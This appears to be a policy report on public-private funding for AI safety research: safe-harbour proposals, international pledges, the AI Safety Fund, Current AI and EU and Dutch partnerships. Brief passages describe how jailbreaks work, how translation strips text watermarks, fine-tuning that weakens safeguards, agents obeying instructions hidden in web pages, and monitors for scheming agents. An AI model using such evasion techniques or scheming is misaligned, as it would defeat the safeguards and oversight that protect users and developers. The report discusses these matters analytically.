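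In March 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour for good-faith research. Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test its systems responsibly and follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws. The technical commitment would protect them from losing their accounts for the same work. The technical commitment matters more for daily research, since a company can close an account in minutes and most researchers will never face a lawsuit.

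It is difficult to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, but NAIRR could help because its reviewers already examine each project's team and purpose. NSF could ask every company that contributes a model to exempt approved projects from its ban on bypassing safeguards, under agreed security rules. Reviewers would need more security expertise than they need for ordinary computing requests, and a company should not be able to use its seat on the matching committee to veto a test of its own model.

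A safe harbour would not give anyone access to closed weights or oblige a company to renew donated access. To secure either, a programme needs a contract signed before the research begins. The contract could require the supplier to keep a named version of the model available until the project ends, and let the supplier delay publication only for a short, fixed period to repair a security flaw. NSF could also buy some access, which would make the research less dependent on donations, though the company's terms of use would still apply unless NSF negotiated better ones.

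## International pledges and funds: the network of AI safety institutes, Current AI and the proposed UN fund

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network links the government bodies that test and study advanced AI, including UK AISI and its American counterpart. At the launch, public agencies and private funders promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or heavily altered).

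A month earlier, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* had already called on "public and private funders" to support this research, which deals with fraud, impersonation and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People already cause these harms with AI tools, whereas the Alignment Project mostly studies how to keep future systems under control.

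### What the $11 million consisted of

*U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American AI safety institute, lists six contributors.

| Contributor | What it is | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| USAID | US foreign aid agency | $3.8 million in the 2025 fiscal year |
| CSIRO | Australia's national science agency | $1.42 million a year (A$2.2 million) |
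| South Korea | Government, through its AI safety institute's programme | $1.8 million a year for four years, $7.2 million in all |
| Knight Foundation | US philanthropic foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund | Fund backed by frontier labs and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | US philanthropic organisation | $250,000 in 2025 |

In millions of dollars, the full sums are 3.8 + 1.42 + 7.2 + 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 16.67. Counting only the first year of Korea's contribution gives 11.27, which matches the headline figure. NIST doesn't show its calculation, but this is the natural explanation. The headline figure therefore leaves out the later years of Korea's contribution, but it isn't a clean annual total because the Knight Foundation's $3 million has no stated period.

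NIST was less cautious in counting USAID's $3.8 million, which was for training, research and the use of safe AI in the countries where USAID worked, "including" research on synthetic content. If a quarter of the money had gone to such research, counting only that share would have reduced the total from $11.27 million to $8.42 million.

It is also unclear whether the Australian money is new. According to NIST's fact sheet, Korea "will commit" its contribution, but CSIRO "is investing" $1.42 million a year. The present tense suggests that CSIRO may already have been funding this work, in which case the pledge presented existing research as part of an international effort. The wording is weak evidence, though, and CSIRO could equally have approved new money just before the meeting.

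### A shared agenda and separate budgets

These pledges supported one research agenda, but each contributor chose its own projects and wrote its own contracts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) commits the members to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. It doesn't set up a budget, a common account or a joint selection panel, and it qualifies most of its plans with "as appropriate".

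The network had only an outline of the agenda when the funders made their promises. Australia and Canada led the work on the full version, which appeared eight months later as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025). It poses four broad questions:

1. How can researchers test and improve the safeguards that stop a model from producing harmful content?
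2. How well do current methods of labelling and tracing AI-generated content work?
3. How does synthetic content spread, and what does it do to public trust?
4. Which new methods could help?

The second and fourth questions include watermarks, hidden signals that let a detector recognise a model's output. A common way to watermark text is to use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, green and red, and make the model slightly more likely to use green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be green, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance.

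Translation destroys this signal because it replaces every word, and the new words are no more likely to be green than red. The share of green words falls back to about half, so the detector can't identify the watermark. The agenda therefore includes research on text watermarks that survive translation. Such research is a good candidate for international funding, since a government that works in one language has less reason to pay for it.

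In the agenda, the network also calls for academics to do more independent research on preventing models from producing non-consensual intimate images. Companies do much of this work because they have the resources. One problem academics could study is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular use. Even small, seemingly harmless adjustments can weaken a model's safeguards. An outside team could measure how often this happens across several companies' models, including models that anyone can download and alter.

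However, the agenda guides spending only loosely. It doesn't bind the members, and its list of topics is "neither exhaustive nor ranked by importance". Almost any project on deepfakes would fit, so a funder could keep its pledge without changing its plans.

Separate budgets can also leave gaps. Suppose three agencies each have $1 million, and each decides on its own that image watermarks are the most promising topic. They might fund three similar projects and none on translation. A joint panel with $3 million would see all the proposals together and could spread the money across topics.

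Some funders coordinate more closely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint call with Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, the British research agency that also backs the Alignment Project. It covers the risks that arise when AI agents belonging to different people or companies interact. Researchers can learn what all five funders want from a single call, which was never possible with the six contributors of 2024.

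Aligned pledges are quick to arrange. Nobody had to negotiate who would hold the money or whose law would govern the grants, and each agency could follow its existing rules. The contributors also didn't depend on one another, which mattered within weeks.

### What became of the pledges

On 24 January 2025, nine weeks after the San Francisco meeting, the new Trump administration suspended all USAID projects and awards. O'Shaughnessy's *Where the Money Went* describes how researchers from the University of Notre Dame learned of the order by email while running an education project in Kinshasa. The agency officially closed on 1 July. NPR's *USAID officially shuts down and merges remaining operations with State Department* (2025) reports that by then the administration had ended more than 80% of the agency's programmes and was moving the rest to the State Department.

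It is unknown whether any of the $3.8 million reached researchers. The suspension came less than four months into the fiscal year for which USAID had promised the money, so at best there was little time to spend it. The State Department could have continued the work, but there is no sign that it did.

USAID had supplied a third of the headline total. Without its money, the total falls from $11.27 million to $7.47 million and the private share rises from 38% to 57%, leaving the plan mainly dependent on foundations and the AI Safety Fund rather than governments.

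The loss did not directly affect the other contributors, since Korea and Australia could keep paying for their own projects, but no contributor had a duty to fill the gap. A pooled fund would have protected researchers better only if USAID had paid its share in advance, because a promise to pay later would have failed in the same way.

The United States, which had chaired the network, hosted its launch and announced the pledges, also dropped out of the research agenda. The version published two weeks after USAID closed lists nine supporters, which are all the network's original members except the United States.

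The AI Safety Fund kept the first part of its promise in December 2024, when it opened a call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024). One of the call's five themes was the authentication of synthetic media. The fund sought ways to test whether watermarks and similar labels withstand attempts to remove or forge them, which is close to the network's second question.

The grants that followed are harder to match to the pledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, most of them on biological risks, cybersecurity or the behaviour of AI agents. None of the titles mentions synthetic content, even though $1 million would have paid for two grants of the maximum size. Some projects may cover the subject without naming it in their titles, as the Forum's annual report includes synthetic content among the risks that the round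 addresses.

It is also unclear how much Korea, CSIRO, the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network have paid. Korea's four-year pledge period has not ended. The network could settle the question at almost no cost by publishing a yearly table of money promised, money awarded and projects funded.

### The network turns to measurement

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network of AI safety institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a way to keep up with the technology. All ten members remain, including the United States.

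The new name describes work that the network had begun at its launch. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up. According to NIST, the exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results. Two institutes could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model just because their methods differed.

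In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guide, which covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, since a poorly designed test can make a capable model look weak. The members plan to write more guidance, especially on AI agents.

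This work is useful, but it isn't research funding. Each institute pays its own staff, and the institutes don't have to agree on how to divide money. Neither the press release about the new name nor the institute's account of the Seoul meeting mentions the 2024 pledges. The French institute contributed an article on what evaluators should do when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform, then running a quick version before a thorough one.

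### The AI Safety Fund

Among the larger contributors to the 2024 pledge, the AI Safety Fund is the smallest but has made the most visible grants. The frontier AI companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with four private donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Sciences in later lists) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) put its size at more than $10 million, and the latest figure is $12 million. The backers have not published how much each gave.

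No government pays into the fund, so on its own it is not co-funding in the sense used here. It became part of a public-private arrangement when it joined the network's pledge. It is a useful comparison for the Alignment Project because three of the four companies support both.

The companies created the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association for AI safety, but they did not run it at first. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered it independently. The money then went out in two rounds:

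| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Awarded | From April 2024 | November 2025 |
| How researchers entered | By invitation | Open calls, with over 100 proposals |
| Grants | 12 | 11 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Average | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |

The totals come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) and add up to about $9.2 million. The Forum's executive director writes in the same report that it allocated more than $10 million through the fund. The difference might be administrative costs, or money reserved but not yet awarded. Between $2 million and $3 million of the $12 million may be left, depending on which figure is right. The Forum plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, so another broad competition looks unlikely unless the backers add money.

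#### What the grants paid for

The fund supports research on the most advanced models, but only on versions that companies have already released. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* states this restriction without explaining it. The restriction is partly practical, because outsiders normally can't access an unreleased model. But it also excludes research done before release, when a company may already be using a powerful model internally and a test could still change the decision to launch it.

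Within that limit, the fund has paid for research that directly concerns its sponsors' products. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the fund's support. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. A model that answers them well could help a scientist whose experiment has failed, but it could also help someone who intends harm. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test on any company's model.

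Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether a model would help someone develop bacterial weapons. The prompts follow the steps an attacker would have to take, so a developer can see where a safeguard would help most. At the time of the annual report, the team was waiting for a review of whether publication would be dangerous, a decision that outsiders have to take on trust because they can't see the material.

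In the second round, Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues a goal its users didn't give it. The monitors are "black box", meaning they rely only on what an agent writes and does, so a customer could use one without the developer's help. A team at Morgan State University is comparing how well people handle cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools.

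These projects could embarrass their sponsors sooner than most of the known Alignment Project grants, because a virology test can show within a day that one company's model is more dangerous than another's. The companies also have good reasons to want such tests, since they all need to know what their models can do and none benefits much from keeping the method to itself.

#### From an outside administrator to the industry's own forum

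In its December 2024 call, Meridian promised applicants that the fund was independent of its funders and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. Grants could be worth up to $500,000 and last up to a year. Assessors were to consider eight criteria, including likely impact, a plan for peer review and open access to the results. The fund could also show strong applications to other donors if the applicant agreed.

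Applications closed on 31 January 2025. On 12 May the Meridian Institute (2025), the private fund's independent administrator, announced that it would wind down, citing a shrinking list of projects and the difficult climate for American non-profits. Its chair also blamed recent policy shifts. Changes in public policy thus contributed to the loss of the administrator, even though the fund took no government money.

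The Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund and announced the second round of grants in December. Successful applicants had by then waited more than ten months for funding for projects limited to twelve months. The delay is serious because the models under study may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

The change also weakened the firewall. The Forum's six board members work for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly in policy or public affairs. A researcher who wants to show that Microsoft's AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page now has to apply to an organisation whose board includes Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

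Board members did not necessarily pick the winners. Meridian may have done much of the assessment before it closed, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the review as rigorous. But the Forum did not explain in its announcement who made the final choice, or whether a written rule kept the board out. The 2024 promise of independence was credible largely because a separate organisation made it. The Forum still describes the research as independent on its *AI Safety Fund* page. It could support that description by publishing the reviewers' names and a rule that bars member companies from selection, or by finding another outside administrator.

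The fund's experience also shows that an independent intermediary can keep sponsors out of decisions about individual grants only while it stays in business. Meridian filled this role for about a year and a half, and the fund's backers had apparently not arranged for another independent body to replace it.

### Current AI

Current AI is a much bigger public-private partnership, launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. It began with $400 million in commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years. Its supporters included the French government, American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, and companies including Google and Salesforce. Martin Tisné, who heads a philanthropic initiative called the AI Collaborative, led the effort to create it.

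Current AI's initial funding is about 36 times the network's headline pledge, but it has a different purpose. Current AI supports "public interest" AI, prioritising better access to data, open tools that anyone can use and build on, and ways to hold AI developers accountable. A typical project might collect recordings of a language that commercial speech recognisers handle badly. This would make AI more useful to the language's speakers, but it would not help anyone control a system that pursues the wrong goal.

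Some of the work could still contribute to safety. Accountability includes audits, and an auditor who checks whether a model discriminates needs many of the same skills as one who checks whether it deceives. Open tools can let researchers study a model without asking a company for permission. But openness can conflict with safety when the tool is a powerful model, because its developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

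Even a small share of Current AI's $400 million in initial commitments would matter to a field as small as AI safety. A tenth of it would exceed the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's announcement of its own grant. But the partnership's stated priorities don't reserve any share for safety, so the $400 million shouldn't count as safety funding.

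Here too, the figures don't show how much money was paid. The $400 million was a set of commitments, and the other $2.1 billion was a target. Contributors might pay over several years or count projects they would have supported anyway.

Current AI's broad purpose makes it easier to bring governments and companies together. A minister can defend spending on local languages or health data as a benefit to voters, and a company can support both without agreeing to have its products tested. Such a coalition can most easily leave out the research that companies would find least comfortable.

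### The proposed UN fund

The United Nations' advisory body on AI recommended a fund for countries with little access to AI in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would have an independent governing structure and use money and in-kind contributions from governments and private donors to provide computing power, data and training. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose voluntary ways to finance this kind of capacity. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, he called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion.

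Contributions to the proposed UN fund would be voluntary, unlike the dues that members must pay toward the UN's regular budget. The $3 billion target is therefore an aspiration until donors sign agreements.

Voluntary funding also gives donors influence, because they can earmark contributions, restricting them to a certain country or purpose. Suppose a cloud company gives $100 million in credits that work only on its own machines. Universities in poorer countries would get computing power they couldn't otherwise afford, and the company would benefit from having more engineers trained on its platform. A governing board could refuse such terms, but that would be hard for a fund with a large target and few donors.

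The proposal is mainly about development, and only a small part of it would plausibly be for safety, but that part could still be valuable. Safety tests in English may miss failures in Swahili or Bengali, and people who speak a language well are best placed to find them. Kenya is the only African member of the network of institutes. A capacity fund could pay for the trained evaluators and computing power that a country needs to make much use of the guide the network completed in Seoul.

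USAID's $3.8 million had a similar mix of aims. It was meant to help partner countries use AI safely, including work on synthetic content. Its loss left a gap in the same area that the UN fund would cover and showed the risk of relying on one rich donor.

### Proposals for a joint safety laboratory

In July 2026 the letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a government-backed international effort. Researchers had already proposed several ways to organise one.

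*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power. The paper compares the project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. The project would need agreements with AI developers to study their most advanced models. The paper cautions that companies might not want to give this access, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do most good.

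Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose that a single secure international institution develop the most advanced AI, while governments prohibit such development everywhere else. A safety laboratory could start with a few willing countries, but MAGIC would work only if governments could stop everyone else from developing such AI, including companies that have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

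A fund would cost less than a laboratory and start sooner. It would pay researchers under common rules while they stayed at their own universities, much as the UK-led Alignment Project does with several countries' support. But it couldn't provide a shared machine or a secure place to examine a company's unreleased model.

#### Secrets

National security limits what governments will share. For the joint test that accompanied the network's launch in 2024, the institutes used a model that was already public and examined subjects that no government needed to keep secret. At the launch, the United States also announced a taskforce to test AI models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. Its members came only from American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, and one of its aims was to maintain American leadership in AI.

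There is good reason for this, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain much of the information needed to build one. At the Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test models, but accepted that they should withhold dangerous datasets.

A joint laboratory could therefore work far more easily on subjects that require few secrets, such as interpretability on open models, watermarks and test methods. Research on the most dangerous abilities of the newest models would involve sharing many secrets, which close allies would find easier than members of a body open to every country. But a body limited to allies would leave out China, and any safety measure that only some leading developers adopt may put those developers at a disadvantage.

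#### National returns

Governments also want their money to benefit their own researchers. The European Space Agency has a formal rule that each member's companies receive contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays. Suppose one country supplies $40 million of a $100 million safety fund. If that country's teams submit a quarter of the best proposals, selection on merit would give them about $25 million. A rule like the agency's would move another $15 million to them from better projects elsewhere.

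The public contributors of 2024 avoided this problem by keeping their money at home or under national control. Korea planned to spend through its own institute, CSIRO is itself a research agency, and USAID intended to work in the countries it had chosen. Canada similarly funded Canadian teams within the Alignment Project. Parallel awards of this kind preserve a joint selection process and still let each minister show that local teams won funding. They don't solve the problem for a laboratory, because it has to be in one country, which gains most of the jobs.

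#### Who admits the companies

A laboratory that wants to study the newest models needs cooperation from the companies that build them, so someone has to decide which companies may take part and on what terms. At the Frontier Model Forum, the companies decide among themselves. A member must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information with each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. The Forum also has a mandate to set up such sharing with governments and civil society, but this agreement covered only companies.

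A government-backed laboratory could reverse the arrangement by letting governments set the conditions. Companies would have to provide a model for testing if they wanted a say in common safety standards. This would work best if every leading developer had to accept the same terms. If participation were voluntary, the companies with the most to hide could stay away, and the laboratory would have an incentive to relax its conditions to keep the others.

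Charging the companies for membership would raise money but make the laboratory dependent on them as well. Compulsory fees, set by law and independent of the laboratory's findings, would give a company less power than a donation it could withdraw. But governments would have to agree on who collects the fee from a company that operates in dozens of countries, and those with the largest AI companies would have the most influence over that decision.

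## European research partnerships: companies help write the programme and match the money

The European Union gives companies a formal role in deciding what its AI research programme funds. In June 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, signed an agreement with the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), whose members include companies, universities and research institutes. According to Adra's *European Commission and the AI, Data and Robotics Association sign partnership* (2021), each side was to invest €1.3 billion between 2021 and 2030. The public half comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027.

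NSF kept Amazon out of project selection in the fairness programme, but Amazon's part in drafting the call is unknown. The European Commission's *Memorandum of Understanding for the Co-programmed European Partnership* (2021), by contrast, openly sets out industry's part in drafting. The memorandum is not legally binding, and each side only "envisages" spending "up to" €1.3 billion, although the private side is supposed to at least match the EU's contribution.

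### How a topic gets into a call

Under the memorandum, a research topic goes through these steps:

1. Adra consults its members and others and draws up an agenda for several years, which the Commission also has to agree.
2. Adra advises the Commission on priorities and on the topics of individual calls. The Commission has undertaken to consult Adra regularly and take its advice into account.
3. The Commission writes the calls, and committees of officials from the member states examine them.
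4. Researchers and companies apply in open competitions under the usual Horizon Europe rules, whether or not they belong to Adra.

Adra can't impose a topic and has no stated role in choosing which applicants get funded. But its members can apply for money on topics they suggested, and they probably know earlier than other applicants what the Commission is considering. Adra and the Commission meet in a Partnership Board, which may adopt rules against conflicts of interest but doesn't have to.

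Adra's advice reflects more than the view of industry. Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2024), who edited its *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*, work at universities and research institutes, as do most of the contributors they list. None of the listed contributors has a company affiliation. The Commission also contributed to the agenda.

The EU also helped pay for the partnership through a project called Adra-e. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a page in the Commission's database of research projects, describes Adra-e as support for both sides. Public money therefore helps the private side decide what to request from the public side, so it is hard to tell whether a topic came from companies, academics or officials.

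### What counts as a private contribution

The companies don't pay their €1.3 billion into a common account. Adra can count two kinds of spending by its members and their affiliates:

- the part of their costs in an EU-funded project that the EU doesn't reimburse;
- the cost of "additional activities", which can include demonstrations, training, publicity for the benefits of AI, and work on standards and regulation.

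Suppose a robot manufacturer spends €1 million on its part of an EU project. If the EU reimburses 60%, the other €400,000 counts as a private contribution. If it reimburses everything, the manufacturer has contributed nothing through the project.

If the EU pays a fraction *r* of project costs, participants pay (1 − *r*)/*r* euros for each euro of EU money. At 60%, the EU's €1.3 billion would bring in about €870 million, so the participants' share of project costs could not fully match the EU's contribution on its own.

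The EU paid a much higher share of costs in earlier partnerships. The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks the EU's spending, found that the EU had paid 91% of project costs in a partnership on robotics and 85% in one on big data. At those rates, €1.3 billion of EU money would bring in only about €130 million to €230 million in matched funding. More than €1 billion would have to come from additional activities, which the members run themselves. The partnership therefore consists mostly of members' pledges to spend on their own related work, with a small amount of matched funding.

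Additional activities must fit the agenda and appear in an annual plan that the Partnership Board approves. This rules out unrelated spending, but not spending that companies had planned anyway. If the robot manufacturer had already decided to spend €2 million on a demonstration, including it in the plan would raise the private total by €2 million without creating any new work.

Counting work on regulation is more troubling, because a company could include money it spends on shaping the rules for its own products. Its engineers should arguably be involved, since a safety standard written without them may be impossible to apply, but that is a poor reason to count the work as matching research money.

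If companies contribute much less than they promised, the Board can recommend that the Commission reduce its own contribution to match. Researchers would then lose public money as well.

### What the auditors found

The Court of Auditors compared Adra's partnership with the two that it replaced.

| Partnership | EU target | Private target | Reported private investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, 2014–2020 | €0.7 billion | €2.1 billion | €2.5 billion |
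| Big Data Value, 2015–2020 | €0.5 billion | €2.0 billion | €2.3 billion |
| AI, Data and Robotics, from 2021 | €1.3 billion | €1.3 billion | No data at the time of the audit |

The earlier partnerships had aimed for €4.1 billion of private investment alongside €1.2 billion from the EU, or about €3.40 for each public euro. The new target is one private euro for each public euro. Some of the fall could reflect a change in what is counted, because the new target excludes spending on factories and on getting products to market, which the old ones may have included. The auditors concluded that the lower target contradicted the EU's aim of attracting more private money into AI research.

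They also could not establish whether the earlier private figures were reliable, because the associations had based them on an anonymised survey. The memorandum with Adra again allows the partners to keep an anonymised record of contributions. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding their research budgets from competitors, but if only the total is available, outsiders can't check whether a company counted a project twice or would have paid for it anyway.

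The European Commission (2024), in its published reply, defended Adra as "instrumental" in organising EU support for AI research. It noted that the association had grown to over 133 members in less than three years and invited outside experts to its discussions. It said direct contributions were low because most AI technologies were at an early stage, and the EU normally pays the full cost of such projects. It had also begun testing a lower funding rate of 60% for some projects closer to the market.

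This reasonably explains why companies pay little towards the projects themselves. The reply is weaker on the indirect investment, because the Commission plans to track it through Adra's own reports. It also expects a ratio of private to public money similar to the earlier partnerships' ratio, which the auditors could not verify.

The auditors were concerned that companies invested too little and that AI grants produced too few patents, not that companies had too much influence over the topics. They saw a need for more applied research that companies could sell. The memorandum sets similar goals. The share of projects with experiments in near-market conditions should rise from 10% after two years to about 40% after eight, while the target for projects with at least one publication stays at 50%. These measures give a team much more credit for putting a more reliable robot into a factory than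 for discovering why a common safety test doesn't work.

### From general-purpose AI to industrial robots

A broad concern about trustworthy AI can become an industrial research topic. At a workshop in July 2023, for example, Adra discussed one of its priorities, "Effective and Trustworthy General-Purpose AI", as a main theme for 2025 to 2027. General-purpose AI means systems that people can adapt to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

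In the agenda that followed in February 2024, Heintz and colleagues devote a chapter to this theme and describe several safety problems. Users can write jailbreaks by hand or add a computed string of characters to a forbidden request. New capabilities and risks may emerge when people use a model for something its developers didn't intend, so auditors need new benchmarks. Chatbots may also manipulate people who treat them as human. Although the association behind the agenda has industrial members, the agenda recommends requiring developers to report on their training data and on harmful incidents.

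The objectives at the end of the same chapter leave out most of these problems, including auditing, jailbreaks and manipulation. They cover better-documented training data, explanations of a model's answers, factual accuracy, stronger reasoning and models that run on cheaper machines. A separate chapter on technical foundations does list auditable AI and resistance to adversarial manipulation, but mainly for industrial applications. Some of the narrowing therefore happened inside Adra, before the Commission published a call.

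The agenda calls extending software models to robotics an "especially interesting and important challenge". The 2025 work programme included a call on this topic, for robust and trustworthy generative AI in robotics and industrial automation. According to CORDIS's *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation*, the Commission expected projects to contribute substantially to productivity, for instance in car manufacturing or food production. Every proposal had to demonstrate its expected impact on the competitiveness of its chosen sector.

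Such research can still improve safety. A robot arm controlled by a generative model could injure someone if the model misinterprets an instruction, so a method that stops the arm when the model is uncertain would protect workers. But a team that wanted to test whether general-purpose chatbots manipulate their users would have needed a different funding call.

The call resembles the agenda, but that doesn't prove that Adra caused the change. Europe has a strong robotics industry, and the Commission had its own reasons to support it. The call also served a second partnership, Made in Europe, according to Ideal-ist's *Robust and trustworthy GenerativeAI for Robotics and industrial automation*, a guide to EU digital research calls. Made in Europe deals with manufacturing, which may explain the call's emphasis on factories.

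### Explainable and robust AI

In another case, the Commission widened a call to include the newest models. It had planned to open a €30 million call on explainable and robust AI in November 2023, but Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI* records that it cancelled the call after an update in October. The topic returned in 2024. The new version, reproduced in the University of Calgary's *Horizon Europe*, asks for one of two results:

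- more robust and reliable AI systems, with an understanding of the limits within which they work;
- AI systems that are easier to explain and hold to account.

Both explicitly include generative AI models. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission said that the rise of generative AI had required a "drastic change" and that it had updated its planned calls. This probably explains the new version, but the reply doesn't show whether Adra or the Commission's staff asked for it.

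Of the calls described here, this is the closest to safety research on general-purpose models. A team could use it to study why a language model answers two versions of the same question differently, or how to recognise requests the model can't handle reliably. Both results would matter for advanced AI, though the call doesn't cover how to control a capable model that works against its users.

### The calls for 2025 to 2027

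Much of the new money is for applications. The Commission expected its GenAI4EU initiative to provide about €500 million by 2027 for new uses of generative AI in industry and society. The partnership's 2025 calls included a central hub for the initiative and a competition to promote such uses (listed in Ideal-ist's *Challenge-Driven GenAI4EU Booster*).

In December 2025 the Commission adopted the Horizon Europe programme for the following two years. Ideal-ist gives a budget of €678.3 million for its digital topics. The first calls opened in January 2026. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reports that €221.8 million went to a call on trustworthy AI services, data services and strategic autonomy. The call also covers robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds, so most of the money may have little to do with making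 AI safe. The summary gives no separate figure for safety research on general-purpose models.

Several partnership calls concern robotics. Ideal-ist lists one for 2026 on robots for industry and services, and another for 2027 on helping industry to integrate and adopt them. They come under the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, where the priority is putting AI to use.

Adra also works with projects after the Commission has chosen them. Under one 2025 call in CORDIS, applicants must set aside tasks for "cohesion activities" with the association, and a CORDIS entry for 2026 repeats the condition. This can help teams find partners and avoid duplicating one another's work, but even a university group that isn't a member of Adra must plan to spend part of its project working with the association. Another 2026 call in CORDIS encourages organisers of AI competitions to seek sponsors. A sponsor could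 pay for bigger prizes, but it might also prefer tasks that suit its own products.

The partnership plans only part of the EU's AI research. The European Court of Auditors found that it accounted for 15% of AI grants under Horizon Europe at the end of 2022. Researchers whose questions don't interest Adra can therefore seek grants elsewhere in the programme, which limits the harm if Adra's agenda is too narrow.

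### ROBUST: university laboratories with company partners

In the Netherlands, companies work with researchers much more directly. ROBUST is a ten-year programme on trustworthy AI in which companies help pay for university laboratories and take part in the research. The Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network of such laboratories, organises the programme, and the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national science funder, supports it under a scheme for long-term public-private consortia.

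The University of Amsterdam's *Total project budget of over 87 million, including 17 new labs* (2023) gives a total budget of €87.3 million. NWO provides €25 million (29%) and the economics ministry €7.5 million (9%). The remaining €54.8 million (63%) comes from companies, universities and other partners. The companies' share must be smaller than 63%, because public universities also contribute. It is unclear how much of the money is cash.

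The budget had shrunk by almost €8 million since the first announcement. University of Amsterdam's *UvA-led consortium wins NWO support for long-term programme on trustworthy AI* (2021) gave a total of over €95 million. NWO's contribution stayed at €25 million, so the reduction came from the other contributions.

ICAI's *About the ROBUST program* lists 17 knowledge institutes, 19 industrial partners that contribute funding and 15 other partners. They planned 17 new laboratories with 170 doctoral posts. The whole budget works out to about €514,000 per post, which also has to cover supervision and all other programme costs.

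#### What the laboratories study

ICAI defines trustworthy AI by six qualities: accuracy, explainability, reliability, repeatability, resilience and safety. The ROBUST programme applies them to social problems in areas such as health care, logistics, media, food and energy, according to Maastricht University's *Artificial Intelligence programme ROBUST receives additional €25 million in funding from NWO*. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry and research organisation, calls methods for explaining and evaluating AI an essential part of the work.

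The AI4MRI laboratory in Leiden works on magnetic resonance imaging. Patients often move during a scan and blur the image, so Leiden University (2023) wants to find ways to get a good picture despite slight movement. A research group from the university's governance faculty will also examine how the technology affects the workplace. Company-backed laboratories can therefore study more than how to improve a product, though a narrow engineering contract might well have left the workplace question out.

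*Trustworthy AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (van Gerven, 2024) describes another team's work on AI for making computer chips. A chip factory needs accurate AI whose decisions engineers can understand. If a system rejects a batch of chips, for example, an engineer has to know whether it found a real defect or reacted to a dirty camera. Better explanations would save the manufacturer money, and other researchers might be able to use the method for systems in hospitals or banks.

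These subjects fit the programme's definition of trustworthy AI, but they differ greatly from research on frontier models. Safer scanners and more reliable chip factories are useful, but they would not help much if a general-purpose AI agent tried to escape its developer's control. Therefore, not all of the €87.3 million should count as AI safety funding in the sense used for the Alignment Project.

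#### Gains from working with a company

A university that studies scans or chip production needs realistic data and people who know how the equipment works. Company partners can supply both, and they can apply a successful method without first having to find it in a published paper. ICAI describes this as "use-inspired research" and presents shared responsibility among companies, universities and other partners as a strength. TU Delft also planned AI clinics for smaller firms alongside its three new laboratories.

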